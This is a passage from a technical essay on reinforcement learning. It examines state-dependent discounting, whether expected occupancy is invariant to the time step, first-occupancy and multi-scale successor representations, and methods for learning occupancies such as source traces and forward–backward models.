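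Value is less sensitive to errors in occupancy than to errors in a per-step discount. If someone overstates a state's occupancy by 1%, that state's contribution to value is 1% too large, wherever the state is. But this doesn't show that people find occupancies easier to state. Someone who can't choose between discounts of 0.990 and 0.991 may find it just as hard to say whether they care about 100 steps or 111.

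### What a fixed γ can still do

For a single γ, both difficulties can be avoided by asking for a half-life in seconds or an effective horizon instead. A half-life in seconds doesn't depend on the time step. A constant stream of reward is worth the reward per step times the effective horizon, so a 1% error in the horizon causes only a 1% error in value. I think this removes most of the case against eliciting a single γ, but it doesn't help much with Γ. When Γ is 1.2, the formula for the horizon gives −5 steps, which is meaningless. Even where Γ is below 1, the person would have to imagine repeating one action in one state forever.

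A fixed γ can also reproduce the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1, there is exactly one set of rewards that gives the right value to every state, and to every action, when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The formula for this "optimizing MDP" is

R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γ E[U*(s′)]

where U* is the utility under optimal behaviour. For the cliff at γ = 0.9, the formula gives the rewards of −3 and −2 that we calculated earlier. The resulting model is right that the agent should jump down, and right about the cost of waiting one step before doing so. It goes wrong about agents that never jump, whose values it puts at −30 and −20.

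This matters less for an agent that always finds the best policy, because it never needs to rank the others. Real agents usually have to choose among imperfect policies, and the optimizing MDP can rank those in the wrong order. Pitis shows that the error for a given policy is a linear function of how far that policy falls short in the model, but a policy with a smaller shortfall doesn't always have a higher true utility.

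The result is also less useful for elicitation than it sounds, because the formula needs U* as an input. At γ = 0 the reward for each action is its long-run utility, so whoever writes down the rewards must already have solved the problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an even simpler construction. If you already know which policy you want, you can reward every action it takes with 1 and every other action with −1. These rewards make the policy optimal but don't capture how much worse the alternatives are.

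### Later work on the axioms

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also derive the variable discount, with a shorter argument. They start from lotteries over finite trajectories and add one axiom, memorylessness, to the standard four. It requires your preference between two futures to stay the same whatever past they share. Together, the axioms again give each transition a reward and a positive multiplier. A stronger axiom, additivity, forces every multiplier to equal 1.

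Bowling and colleagues express the discount as a statement about gambles. A transition has discount γ if putting it in front of two futures shrinks the difference between them to γ times its original size. On the high path, a one-step wait shrinks the difference between jumping and staying forever from 20 to 10, so γ should be 0.5. The corresponding gambles are:

- a 2/3 chance of waiting and then jumping (60), and a 1/3 chance of staying forever (50)
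- a 2/3 chance of waiting and then staying forever (50), and a 1/3 chance of jumping now (70)

Both have an expected utility of 56.7, so the person should be indifferent between them. In principle, nobody needs to state a discount, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs rewards and discounts from preferences like these. But the sensitivity problem remains, because the smaller of the two probabilities is γ/(1+γ), which is 49.75% for γ = 0.990 and 49.77% for γ = 0.991. I doubt anyone's choices are precise enough to tell those apart.

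Their axiom limits discounts to between 0 and 1. If it allowed any non-negative number, it would be equivalent to memorylessness. A constant γ also requires every event to shrink differences between futures by the same factor. The cliff preferences violate this requirement, since waiting shrinks differences by a half on one path and by an eighth on the other. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) uses an axiom of this sort, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) has a similar one called Fixed Discount Indifference.

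Weakening the other axioms tends to make the discount more complicated. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity, which lets someone put safety ahead of any amount of other reward. Rewards then become lists of numbers in order of priority, and each discount becomes a triangular matrix. With two priorities, the discount for each event takes three numbers instead of one. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a form of dynamic consistency but lets preferences depend on the past. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suspect that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible axioms.

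Pitis (2026) returns to discounts above 1 in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, for agents that choose better actions more often but not always. If such an agent's choices are too random, its values can become infinite. Horizon continuity again rules this out.

Another option is to learn the discounts instead of asking for them. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. Training the network to minimise the error in the agent's value predictions can fail, because the network can reduce that error by giving less weight to the future. In one version, the average discount fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three test environments. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training the network to match rewards over several steps, discounted at a separate reference rate. With one learning algorithm,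 the average score of a simulated humanoid rose from 5,371 with a fixed γ to 6,908, and a four-week trial on a delivery company's recommender system also showed gains. These discounts make learning more accurate, but they aren't estimates of anyone's preferences.

Even a variable discount can't represent everything a reasonable person might want. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that values both work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day, discounted at γ = 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day, discounted at γ = 0.9. When the two discounted values are summed, working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20. But the agent faces the same choice tomorrow and puts off work again, so it ends up playing forever.

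Pitis proves that no Γ(s,a) can represent the combined preferences in general, because the discount would have to equal both the discount for work and the discount for play. Pitis proposes enlarging the state so that rewards can depend on what the agent has already done, which takes one extra parameter per objective. Switching from discounts to occupancies doesn't remove the conflict, because each occupancy table has its discounts built in. The agent would need one table for work and another for play.

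## Does expected occupancy stay the same when the time step changes?

Pitis first claimed that expected occupancy stays the same in the 2018 paper on source traces. If we model the same continuous process with larger or smaller steps, such as a second or a tenth of a second, the entry of M for a pair of states "will not change", according to Pitis, "assuming γ is adjusted appropriately". Pitis also quotes Dayan's remark that the matrix "effectively factors out the entire temporal component of the task". A year later, Pitis called the entries "time-scale invariant" and contrasted them with Γ, which depends on the time step.

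Dayan's remark doesn't show whether expected occupancy depends on the time step, because V = Mr puts all the timing into M whatever unit M is in. Pitis gives no proof, but we can test the claim by working from the definition of M. One part of each entry is independent of the step, while the other is a number of steps and grows as the steps get shorter. Measuring occupancy in seconds removes most of this dependence.

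### Getting there and staying there

An agent that starts in state i can't visit a different state j until it gets there. Let T be the number of steps this takes. Once the agent arrives, the Markov property means that its future visits to j are just like those of an agent that started in j, except that each of them carries an extra discount of γᵀ. Averaging over T gives

M(i,j) = F(i,j) × M(j,j), with F(i,j) = E[γᵀ]

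An agent that never reaches j contributes zero to the first-visit factor F. For the workshop robot at γ = 0.9, the factor from the corridor to the workbench is 0.88. Multiplying it by 7.98, the expected number of discounted steps at the workbench for a robot already there, gives 7.01, as in the table for M. This factorisation is a standard fact about Markov chains.

The first-visit factor depends only on the physical time until arrival. If the agent arrives after T steps of length δ, the arrival time is t = δT. Since γ = exp(−ρδ), the discount γᵀ equals exp(−ρδT), or exp(−ρt). A two-second trip has the same factor whether we divide it into two steps or two hundred.

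M(j,j) changes with the time step δ because it counts steps. A robot that stays at the workbench for ten seconds makes ten visits in a model with one-second steps and a hundred with tenth-of-a-second steps. So M(j,j) grows roughly as 1/δ, and M(i,j) grows with it. Multiplying by δ converts the count to seconds and removes this growth.

Pitis's claim can be read as correct without any change of unit, because it mentions only the steps between the two states. If we refine the route from i to j but leave j as a single step, the entry stays the same. The same is true if j is a momentary event, such as a door slamming, which happens once however finely we divide time. M(j,j) then depends only on the physical time between slams. But most states last for a while, and refining a model usually divides them too.

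### Two seconds in A, three seconds in B

Suppose an agent spends 2 seconds in A and then 3 seconds in B, and then the process ends. The discount is 0.9 per second. With one-second steps, the agent's three visits to B have weights of 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which add up to 2.195. With half-second steps, there are six visits to B, and their weights add up to 4.278.

| Step length | γ | First-visit factor for B | Discounted visits to B | Discounted seconds in B |
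|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.195 | 2.195 |
| 0.5 s | 0.949 | 0.81 | 4.278 | 2.139 |
| 0.1 s | 0.990 | 0.81 | 20.94 | 2.094 |
| 0.01 s | 0.999 | 0.81 | 208.5 | 2.085 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.81 | infinite | 2.083 |

When the step is half as long, the number of visits almost doubles, but the number of seconds falls only slightly. It falls because the model gives a whole step the weight that belongs to its first instant, which overstates the weight of the rest of the step. The overstatement is roughly (1−γ)/2, which is 5% at γ = 0.9 and 0.5% at γ = 0.99, so it hardly matters for most engineered systems. Multiplying the count by the discounted length of one step, (1−γ)/ρ, instead of δ removes the overstatement entirely and gives 2.083 in every row.

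All of this holds only if the modeller converts γ to the new time step. If the modeller switches to half-second steps and leaves γ at 0.9, the agent needs four steps to reach B and the first-visit factor falls from 0.81 to 0.656. The occupancy of B falls to 1.54 seconds, even though the agent behaves exactly as before.

We can also state occupancies as shares, using (1−γ)M. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) describes such a share as the expected proportion of time the agent spends in a region of the state space, with earlier time counting for more. In the example, B's share is 21.95% for every step length in the table. To get from shares to values, however, we have to multiply by the effective horizon, which approaches 1/ρ seconds as the steps get shorter.

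### What the seconds converge to

When steps are very short, the agent nearly always stays where it is from one step to the next, so it is more convenient to work with rates. Let Q be a matrix whose entry Q(i,j) is the rate at which an agent in state i moves to a different state j. Each diagonal entry Q(i,i) is minus the total rate of leaving i. Over a short step, P is approximately I + δQ and γ is approximately 1 − ρδ. Multiplying these and ignoring terms in δ² gives

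I − γP ≈ δ(ρI − Q)

M is the inverse of the left-hand side, so as δ shrinks,

δM → (ρI − Q)⁻¹

The entries of ρI − Q are rates, measured per second, so the entries of its inverse are times, measured in seconds. For example, if an agent leaves a state at rate q and never returns, its expected discounted time there, starting from that state, is 1/(q + ρ). If we interpret discounting as the process ending at random at rate ρ, this is the average time until the agent leaves or the process ends. The full inverse gives the expected discounted time in each state from each starting state, including all the routes by which the agent might arrive, leave and come back.

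Control theorists already use this matrix or its equivalent for continuous states. In *Infinitesimal Operator World Models*, Hoischen, Bevanda and colleagues (2026) call the inverse the resolvent and apply it to the reward rate to get the value of a policy. *Differential TD Learning for Value Function Approximation* (2016) writes the resolvent as an integral over all future times t, with the probability of being in each state at time t weighted by exp(−ρt). This integral is the continuous-time version of the series I + γP + γ²P² + ….

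If the discount rate differs by state, a diagonal matrix of rates replaces ρI. A state where Γ exceeds 1 has a negative rate, and the limit exists as long as there is discounting in the long run.

The A–B example illustrates the limit when its durations vary. Suppose the agent leaves A at a rate of 1/2 per second and B at 1/3 per second, so the average stays are still 2 and 3 seconds. With ρ = 0.105, the first-visit factor for B is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.105) = 0.83. Once in B, the agent can expect 1/(0.333 + 0.105) = 2.28 discounted seconds there. Multiplying the two gives an expected discounted occupancy of 1.88 seconds. The first-visit factor is higher than the 0.81 for a fixed two-second wait because arriving a second early adds more to the factor than arriving a second late takes away.

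This version also reveals a limit to what I said about the first-visit factor. Suppose the model records the agent's state only at regular intervals:

| Interval | First-visit factor for B | Discounted seconds in B, starting in B | Discounted seconds in B, starting in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.65 | 2.82 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 s | 0.74 | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| 0.1 s | 0.81 | 2.33 | 1.88 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 2.28 | 1.88 |

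The first-visit factor is now too low for long intervals. An agent that arrives in B between two records appears there only at the next one, or not at all if it leaves before then. So the factor is exactly the same at every step length only if arrivals always fall on a step boundary, as they did with fixed durations. The time spent in B is too high, because the model counts a whole interval for the record at the start. The two errors nearly cancel, and the occupancy of B from A is within about 2% of its limit even with one-second intervals.

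### Rewards, policies and states at a finer step

Occupancy in seconds must be multiplied by reward per second. If B gives a reward of 1 per second, the value from A in the fixed-duration example is 2.139 with half-second steps. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems that change smoothly, a policy's value approaches its continuous-time value as the step shrinks, provided both γ and the rewards are converted. A one-off reward, such as a delivery fee, belongs to the moment of arrival, so the modeller should multiply it by the first-visit factor and not by the length of a step.

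The agent's behaviour also has to stay the same. A shorter step gives the agent more opportunities to decide, so the same written policy can produce different movements. For example, a robot might travel along a corridor at one metre per second, choosing left or right at random at each step. With one-second steps, it will typically be about 10 metres from its starting point after 100 seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it will be only about 1 metre away, because its many small moves mostly cancel out. Its occupancies will then be concentrated around the starting point, and no conversion of γ can correct for that.

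To avoid this when an agent explores, Tallec and colleagues use random noise that fades at a fixed rate per second, so the agent keeps pushing in one direction for a similar length of time at any step length. (They also prove that the values of different actions become indistinguishable as the step shrinks, which is a separate problem for an agent that has to choose between them.)

The states may also no longer satisfy the Markov property at the finer step. In the example with fixed durations, knowing that the agent is in A isn't enough to predict when it will leave. The model needs separate states for the first second in A, the next second in A and so on. B is split in the same way, and we add up the occupancies of its states to get the occupancy of B. Halving the step doubles the number of these states, but the total in seconds is still meaningful.

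The workshop robot is a harder case. If its table describes one-second steps, no table of half-second probabilities for the same three states gives the original table when multiplied by itself. The original table rules out getting from the corridor to the charger within one second, but a robot that could reach the workbench in half a second and run low on battery in the next half-second would sometimes do so. To refine the model, its designer would have to add states, such as "on the way to the workbench", and decide whether time spent there counts as time in the corridor.

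A modeller who adds states may have to go back to the person whose preferences the model describes. Recall the jump from the high path to the middle path, which we split into a step to the edge and a drop. However we divide the discount of 0.9 between the two, the first-visit factor from the high path to the middle path is still 0.9, so the occupancies of the middle and low paths don't change. The only new number is the occupancy of the edge, which equals the discount we choose for the first step. Someone who had already stated the occupancies of the lower paths wouldn't need to revise them, but we would still have to ask about the edge if anything there mattered. I think the real advantage of occupancies over Γ here is that refining one part of the model leaves the answers about later states intact.

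### A representation made only of first visits

Moskovitz and colleagues store first-visit factors on their own, without the time that follows. They call the result the first-occupancy representation. Its entry for a state and itself is 1, and its other entries follow the rule

F(i,j) = γ Σ P(i,k) F(k,j)

This is the Bellman equation for M, except that counting stops as soon as the agent reaches j. Every entry is a unitless number between 0 and 1. For states that last, this is the part of M that Pitis's claim fits exactly, provided the model captures the moment of arrival.

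First-visit factors also multiply along a route. The workshop robot can only get from the corridor to the charger by way of the workbench. Its factor is 0.88 from corridor to workbench and 0.47 from workbench to charger, so its factor from corridor to charger is 0.42. Multiplying the occupancies for the same two legs, 7.01 and 1.31, gives 9.2, while the true occupancy of the charger from the corridor is 1.15. Occupancies don't multiply this way because each already includes repeated visits.

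Moskovitz and colleagues use the multiplication rule for planning. Suppose an agent has one policy that only moves right and another that only moves up, and the goal is above and to the right, so neither policy reaches it alone. The agent can look for a subgoal at which to switch policies by multiplying the factor for reaching the subgoal under one policy by the factor for reaching the goal from there under another. Repeating this calculation allows more switches. If movement is deterministic and some sequence of the stored policies reaches the goal, the method finds the shortest route those policies can produce.

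The test used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with four policies that each moved in a single direction. After three rounds of planning, the agent collected as much reward as one that ran value iteration until it converged. Value iteration did far worse when limited to three rounds.

In another test, only the first arrival at a goal counted. A simulated car had to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The task was to pick, from nine policies that differed in engine power, the one that would reach a randomly placed goal soonest. Ordinary occupancy gave too much credit to policies that slowed down near the goal, because they spent more time there. The policies selected this way were worth much less than estimated. Estimates based on first occupancy were close to the true values and led to nearly optimal choices.

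First-visit factors aren't enough for rewards that continue. If the workshop robot earns 1 per second at the workbench, we also need to know how long it will stay and how often it will return. The factors also still depend on the discount rate. A sure arrival in two seconds has a factor of 0.81 if the discount is 0.9 per second, but 0.25 if it is 0.5 per second.

### One time scale or several

In *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018) object that the successor representation imposes a single exponential time scale on the future. In their example, a cue is followed by two rewards, A and B, and B takes twice as long to arrive. They set γ to 0.9 per unit of time without knowing what the units are. If the delays are 1 and 2 units, an agent prefers $1.20 from B to $1 from A, since 0.81 × 1.20 is more than 0.9 × 1. If the delays are 100 and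 200 units, it prefers $1 from A to $30,000 from B.

This is a different problem from the one Pitis raised, although both go by names like "time-scale invariance". Pitis asks what happens when we describe the same process with finer steps. If the only change is from seconds to hundredths of a second, converting γ restores the original preferences. Tiganj and colleagues consider an agent that encounters some processes lasting seconds and others lasting hours, and doesn't know in advance which will matter. Their examples include sipping a coffee, which has an immediate taste but a stimulating effect only some minutes later, and taking a 20-minute train ride. No single discount rate can be sensitive to differences on all of these scales. An agent with a half-life of ten seconds gives almost no weight to where the train goes, while one with a half-life of a day barely distinguishes between a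 coffee now and a coffee in ten minutes.

Their alternative is a timeline of the future on a logarithmic scale, which gives as much space to the interval from 1 to 2 seconds as to the interval from 100 to 200. The model builds it from a memory of the past, in which each event activates a set of units that decay at different rates. By comparing these units, the model can estimate how long ago the event happened, though less precisely for older events. Whenever a new state occurs, the model links it to this memory. It can then use the links in the other direction to estimate what will follow each state, and when.

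Summing the predicted rewards along this timeline weights each reward in proportion to 1/delay. In the example with two rewards, B would have to pay more than $2 to beat $1 from A, whether the delays were 1 and 2 or 100 and 200.

The timeline also keeps information that a single total loses. Hot coffee burns your mouth now but is pleasant in a few minutes, and a single value can't express both. Tiganj and colleagues also cite an experiment by Singh and Howard in which people learned a sequence of letters and then judged which of two letters would appear sooner. Their response times grew less than proportionally with the delay to the letter they chose, as expected if they were scanning a compressed timeline.

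Tiganj and colleagues acknowledge that the method has to sample all the possible sequences of events, which may take much longer than temporal-difference learning when the environment is Markov. An agent would still need a model of the world to evaluate a particular series of actions.

A natural way to defend the successor representation is to keep several matrices with different discount rates. Momennejad and Howard take this approach in *Predicting the Future with Multi-scale Successor Representations*, and *Predictive Representations in Hippocampal and Prefrontal Hierarchies* looks for such a range of scales in brain images of people navigating a virtual environment.

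Using several rates helps because many futures can have the same occupancy at a single rate. Suppose a momentary event happens at most once, and its occupancy is 0.81 at a discount of 0.9 per second. It could be certain to happen in two seconds, have a 90% chance of happening in one second, or have an 81% chance of happening now. At a discount of 0.5 per second, these three futures have occupancies of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.81, so a second matrix distinguishes them. More rates can distinguish more complicated futures. The occupancies at all possible rates form the Laplace transform of the agent's future, and inverting the transform recovers the timeline. Tiganj and colleagues use the same relationship for their memory of the past. They note that the decaying units already contain all the information, and that the inversion only makes it easier to read in units of time.

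A small number of matrices can be enough. If each half-life is twice the one before, 17 matrices cover half-lives from one second to about 18 hours. But reconstructing the exact timing of events from so few occupancies requires them to be very accurate, because quite different timelines can have similar occupancies at every half-life.

Several rates can also reproduce the 1/delay weighting. Adding up exp(−ρt) evenly over all rates ρ gives exactly 1/t, and a finite set of rates can approximate this over a limited range of delays. But an agent that valued rewards this way would violate Pitis's axiom of dynamic consistency. It would prefer $1.50 after 12 units of time to $1 after 11, but ten units later, when the delays are 2 and 1, it would prefer the $1. The agent would therefore plan to wait for the larger reward and then change its mind. Tiganj and colleagues point out that animals do reverse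 their preferences in this way, so the weighting may describe behaviour well even if it is a poor guide to rational choice. An agent can avoid the conflict by keeping matrices at several rates to predict when things will happen, and using only one of them to value those things.

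## How is expected occupancy learned?

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can calculate M, as we did for the workshop robot. Otherwise, it has to estimate M from experience. It could start in each state many times, count its discounted visits to each state and average the counts, but each count takes a long run. With temporal-difference learning, the agent can instead update its predictions after every step.

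### Updating a row

When the agent moves from state i to state k, Dayan's rule changes row i of M:

M(i,j) ← M(i,j) + α [1(i=j) + γM(k,j) − M(i,j)], for every state j

Here 1(i=j) is 1 if i and j are the same state and 0 otherwise, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. This is the usual rule for learning values, with a visit to j in place of a reward. The first two terms in the bracket are the target, which comes from M's Bellman equation.

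Suppose the workshop robot's initial estimate is the identity matrix, which counts the present visit and predicts no later ones. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, each update moves a row halfway to its target. The lists below give the occupancies of the corridor, charger and workbench, in that order.

| Move | Row that changes | Target | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to workbench | Corridor | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1, 0, 0.45 |
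| Workbench to workbench | Workbench | 0, 0, 1.9 | 0, 0, 1.45 |
| Workbench to charger | Workbench | 0, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.45, 1.23 |
| Charger to corridor | Charger | 0.9, 1, 0.41 | 0.45, 1, 0.20 |

After the fourth move, the robot's estimate of its time at the workbench when starting from the charger is 0.20, although it has never made that trip. The update derived this estimate from the corridor's row. The estimate is still far below the true value of 5.73 because each update carries information back only one step, which is a bigger problem when steps are very short. The third update lowered the workbench's own entry because the robot happened to leave. α has to shrink as the robot gains experience for such chance events to average out.

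### Source traces

Pitis used the columns of M, the source traces, to learn values faster. Suppose the agent leaves state j and finds that the reward plus the discounted value of the next state differs from the value it had stored for j. Call this difference d. One-step learning corrects only the value of j, while Pitis's rule corrects every state i:

V(i) ← V(i) + α M(i,j) d

Pitis gives the example of someone who burns a hand on a hot pan. The burn should make them reach for an oven mitt before approaching the pan. It should also make them more careful around a campfire, which wasn't involved in this burn but could cause another.

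Eligibility traces, an older method, also spread a correction over several states, but only over those the agent has just visited. If the robot goes from the charger to the corridor to the workbench and d is large at the workbench, the eligibility trace gives a weight of 1 to the workbench, 0.9 to the corridor and 0.81 to the charger. These weights would differ on another route. The source trace for the workbench always gives the same three states weights of 7.98, 7.01 and 5.73, because it covers every route the robot could have taken.

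The source trace for j is almost, but not quite, the average eligibility trace on arrival in j. That average weights each earlier state by how often it came before j, whereas the column needs the probability that the earlier state leads to j. Pitis corrects for this with visit counts. After a move from i to j, column j moves towards a target of 1 for j itself plus

γ × (visits to j ÷ visits to i) × column i

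The ratio of counts makes this target noisy. On random processes with 100 states, the column rule did better than Dayan's row rule early on but worse later. Applying both after every step worked better than either alone.

### When the corrections converge

With an exact M, applying every state's expected error at once gives the right values in a single pass. Applying one state's error at a time can make some values worse. In the earlier example with states A and B and γ = 0.5, suppose neither state gives any reward, but the stored values are 2 for A and −2 for B. The expected error at A is −2. With α = 1, correcting for it lowers A's value by 3 and B's by 1, leaving −1 and −3, so B is now further from its true value of 0. Applying B's expected error next brings both values to 0.

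Pitis proves convergence by tracking the rewards that the stored values imply. In the example, these are 2 and −2 at first, then 0 and −2, then 0 and 0. Each correction changes only one of these rewards and improves it, even though the values don't improve every time.

The proof also allows an inaccurate matrix M₀, provided that

‖I − M⁻¹M₀‖ ≤ γ

and that the learning rates shrink suitably and the rewards have bounded variance. The left-hand side is 0 when M₀ equals M. It is γ when M₀ is the identity matrix, which turns the rule into one-step learning. So even a crude M₀ can lead to the right values. The theorem assumes that M₀ stays fixed, however, and Pitis only conjectures that the method converges while the agent is still learning it.

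The alternative is to learn M and r separately and multiply them. If the estimates are off by E and ε, the error in value is

(M + E)(r + ε) − Mr = Er + Mε + Eε

The last term compounds the two errors. If the robot overestimates both its time at the workbench and the reward there by 10%, its values are 21% too high. If E never disappears, the error in value generally remains too. In Pitis's tests, the separate method learned faster at first, but source traces overtook it, and did so sooner when γ was larger. A person who states occupancies and rewards separately has a similar problem, because nothing afterwards corrects the product of the two.

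### The 1,000-state grid

Pitis compared the methods on a 10 × 10 × 10 grid in which the agent moved at random between neighbouring cells. Fifty cells had a reward, γ was 0.95, and the results are averages over 30 such grids. The error is the distance between the lists of estimated and true values. With experience replay, the agent stores its past steps and learns again from three of them after every new step.

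| Method | Steps to reach an error of 3 | Steps to reach an error of 2 | Steps to reach an error of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step learning | 154,000 | 465,000 | 979,000 |
| One-step learning with replay | 58,000 | 161,000 | 319,000 |
| Learned source traces | 58,000 | 158,000 | 335,000 |
| Learned source traces with replay | 41,000 | 100,000 | 189,000 |

Source traces cut the experience needed by about two thirds, but so did replay, which is simpler. Combining the two helped further. The traces need a table of a million entries and thousands of operations per step. This is early evidence from a small problem with a separate table entry for every pair of states, where the agent only predicted values and did not choose actions. The traces also amplify noise, because they spread the effect of each chance event to many states. In the 100-state processes, one-step learning seemed to overtake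 full source traces eventually at every fixed learning rate.

### When there are too many states to list

A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it can't keep a table with a row for each state. A neural network has to estimate occupancies for states the robot has never visited. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) puts the main methods into a common notation.

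Successor features are discounted totals of a few measured quantities, like the household agent's predictions about forks and milk. If φ is the list of these features at each step, the successor features of taking action a in state s are

ψ(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The training target after a step is φ + γψ(s′,a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of ψ. With one feature per state, ψ is a row of M. With fewer features, the agent can't represent every reward. For example, if the features don't include whether a door is open, the agent can't represent a reward for opening it.

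A successor measure keeps track of states themselves, but assigns occupancy to regions instead of single points:

M(s,a,X) = E[discounted number of steps spent in region X]

The network usually learns a density m(s,a,x), which compares the occupancy around state x with how common such states are in the training data. Its target is

(spike at the current state) + γm(s′,a′,x)

The spike counts the present visit, and its size is adjusted for how common the state is in the data. To value an action, the agent averages m × reward over states from the data. For example, if half the robot's data came from the workbench, the density there for a start in the corridor would be 7.01/0.5 = 14.02. Averaging over the data multiplies this by 0.5, which gives the value of 7.01 found earlier.

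A third kind of model produces examples of future states. These "γ-models", also called geometric horizon models, sample from the normalised occupancy, here counted from the next step:

m(X | s,a) = (1−γ) Σ γᵏ Pr(the agent is in X after k + 1 steps)

To make a training example, the algorithm takes the real next state with probability 1−γ. Otherwise, it draws a sample from the current model, starting from that next state. The value of an action is the average reward over many samples, multiplied by the effective horizon.

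This training gets harder as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.99, only one example in a hundred is a real observation, and the model produces the rest. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier models struggled beyond 20 to 50 steps. The paper's own model uses flow matching, in which a network learns to move random noise gradually until it becomes a plausible future state. A simple version draws finished samples from an earlier copy of the model and learns to reproduce them. The improved version also learns the directions in which the earlier copy moves the noise, which makes training less variable. For a simulated walking robot at γ = 0.99, the squared error in value was 28 with the improved version and 225 with the simple one. Two older kinds of generative model had errors of about 2,500 and 3,700.

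### Training first, reward later

Forward–backward representations are a popular way to build the behaviour foundation models mentioned earlier, which learn a whole family of policies before anyone specifies a reward. For the policy with code z, two networks F and B approximate the density as a product:

m(s,a,x) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(x)

The value of an action is the average of m × reward over the data. Since F doesn't depend on x, it comes out of the average:

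value ≈ F(s,a,z) · (average of B(x) × reward at x)

The method uses the average in brackets as the code z. In training, the policy with code z learns to choose the action with the highest F(s,a,z) · z. When a reward is given, the agent computes the reward's code from sample states, and the policy with that code already chooses the actions with the highest estimated value for that reward. If the networks were exact, this policy would be optimal.

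A single representation learned for all rewards usually can't be exact. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that representing every reward perfectly requires codes at least as long as the number of state–action pairs. With shorter codes, the error can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Training is also circular, because the policies depend on the learned representation F, and F has to predict what those policies will do. The usual proof that temporal-difference learning converges therefore doesn't apply. In a test with three states and three actions, errors remained after 100,000 training steps.

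Zheng and colleagues' simpler version learns occupancies only for the policy that collected the data. It then picks the actions that look best for the new reward, assuming the agent returns to that policy afterwards. In the small test, its errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 steps. The table gives its average scores on some of the larger tasks, without further training after the reward arrived. Scores are comparable only within a row.

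| Tasks | Forward–backward | Simpler version | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Robot arm with one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Robot arm with one cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The simpler version scored higher than the original in eight of the ten groups of tasks, though some differences were small. Both did badly with the cube when they received its position directly. The best methods in that case and in the maze learn distances to goals, an approach that may suit tasks that give a reward only at the goal. Di Ventura and colleagues tested several kinds of method in a small grid with four rooms and found that their total errors were similar but had different sources, such as poorly represented rewards or inaccurate occupancies.

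Forward–backward training now extends to humanoid robots. *BFM-Zero* (2025) combines reward-free practice in a simulator with recordings of human movement. Users can then give the controller a reward to maximise or a motion to follow. As *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out, B receives only information about the robot's own body, so a reward for moving a cube or opening a door can't be turned into a code. *P-BFM* (2026) adds perception of the terrain, so the policy can adapt the movement to the ground while the reward still determines what the robot should do.

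Sampling future states can improve forward–backward policies. In *Temporal Difference Flows*, an agent used a flow model to compare 256 of these policies while acting and followed the one with the highest estimated value. This raised its scores by about 30% on average over 22 tasks. Making the same comparison with the forward–backward model's own value estimates lowered its scores on average.

Flow models can also supply new goals to practise. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy recorded behaviour, then tested them on goals that required joining parts of different recordings. Temporal-difference learning can find these combinations because its prediction for the next state may come from another recording, whereas counting visits along each recording would miss them. When the agents also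 trained on goals sampled from a flow model trained this way, average success rose from 31% to 79% in navigation, from 29% to 56% in tasks with images and from 13% to 52% in object manipulation.

### Is γ still fixed before training?

Most of these systems fix the discount factor γ during training. Di Ventura and colleagues define the problem as a family of tasks that differ in their rewards but share the same γ. *ABI* (2026), which trains without rewards on short sequences of actions, also has γ in its training target. The owner of such an agent can give it a new reward but can't make it give more weight to later rewards without retraining it.

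An agent that has an exact table of M and knows γ can recover P from M⁻¹ = I − γP and then recompute M for a different discount factor. An agent whose network only approximates M cannot do this reliably.

Two recent models let the user choose the horizon after training. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) makes γ an input to the network and varies it within a set range during training. It also builds long-horizon predictions from shorter ones. For example, to sample at γ = 0.99 using a model at 0.95, the algorithm takes the real next state 1% of the time. About 20% of the time, it draws a short-horizon sample starting from that next state. The remaining 79% of the time, it draws the short-horizon sample and then a long-horizon sample starting from it.

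An agent can use this model to plan a sequence of existing policies, each with its own horizon. On a task where a robot arm had to arrange four cubes, this planning method succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 9% and 0% for two methods that learn a hierarchy of policies during training. The link between horizons made long-range predictions more accurate but improved planning by only about 5%, perhaps because the plans used horizons of just 50 to 100 steps.

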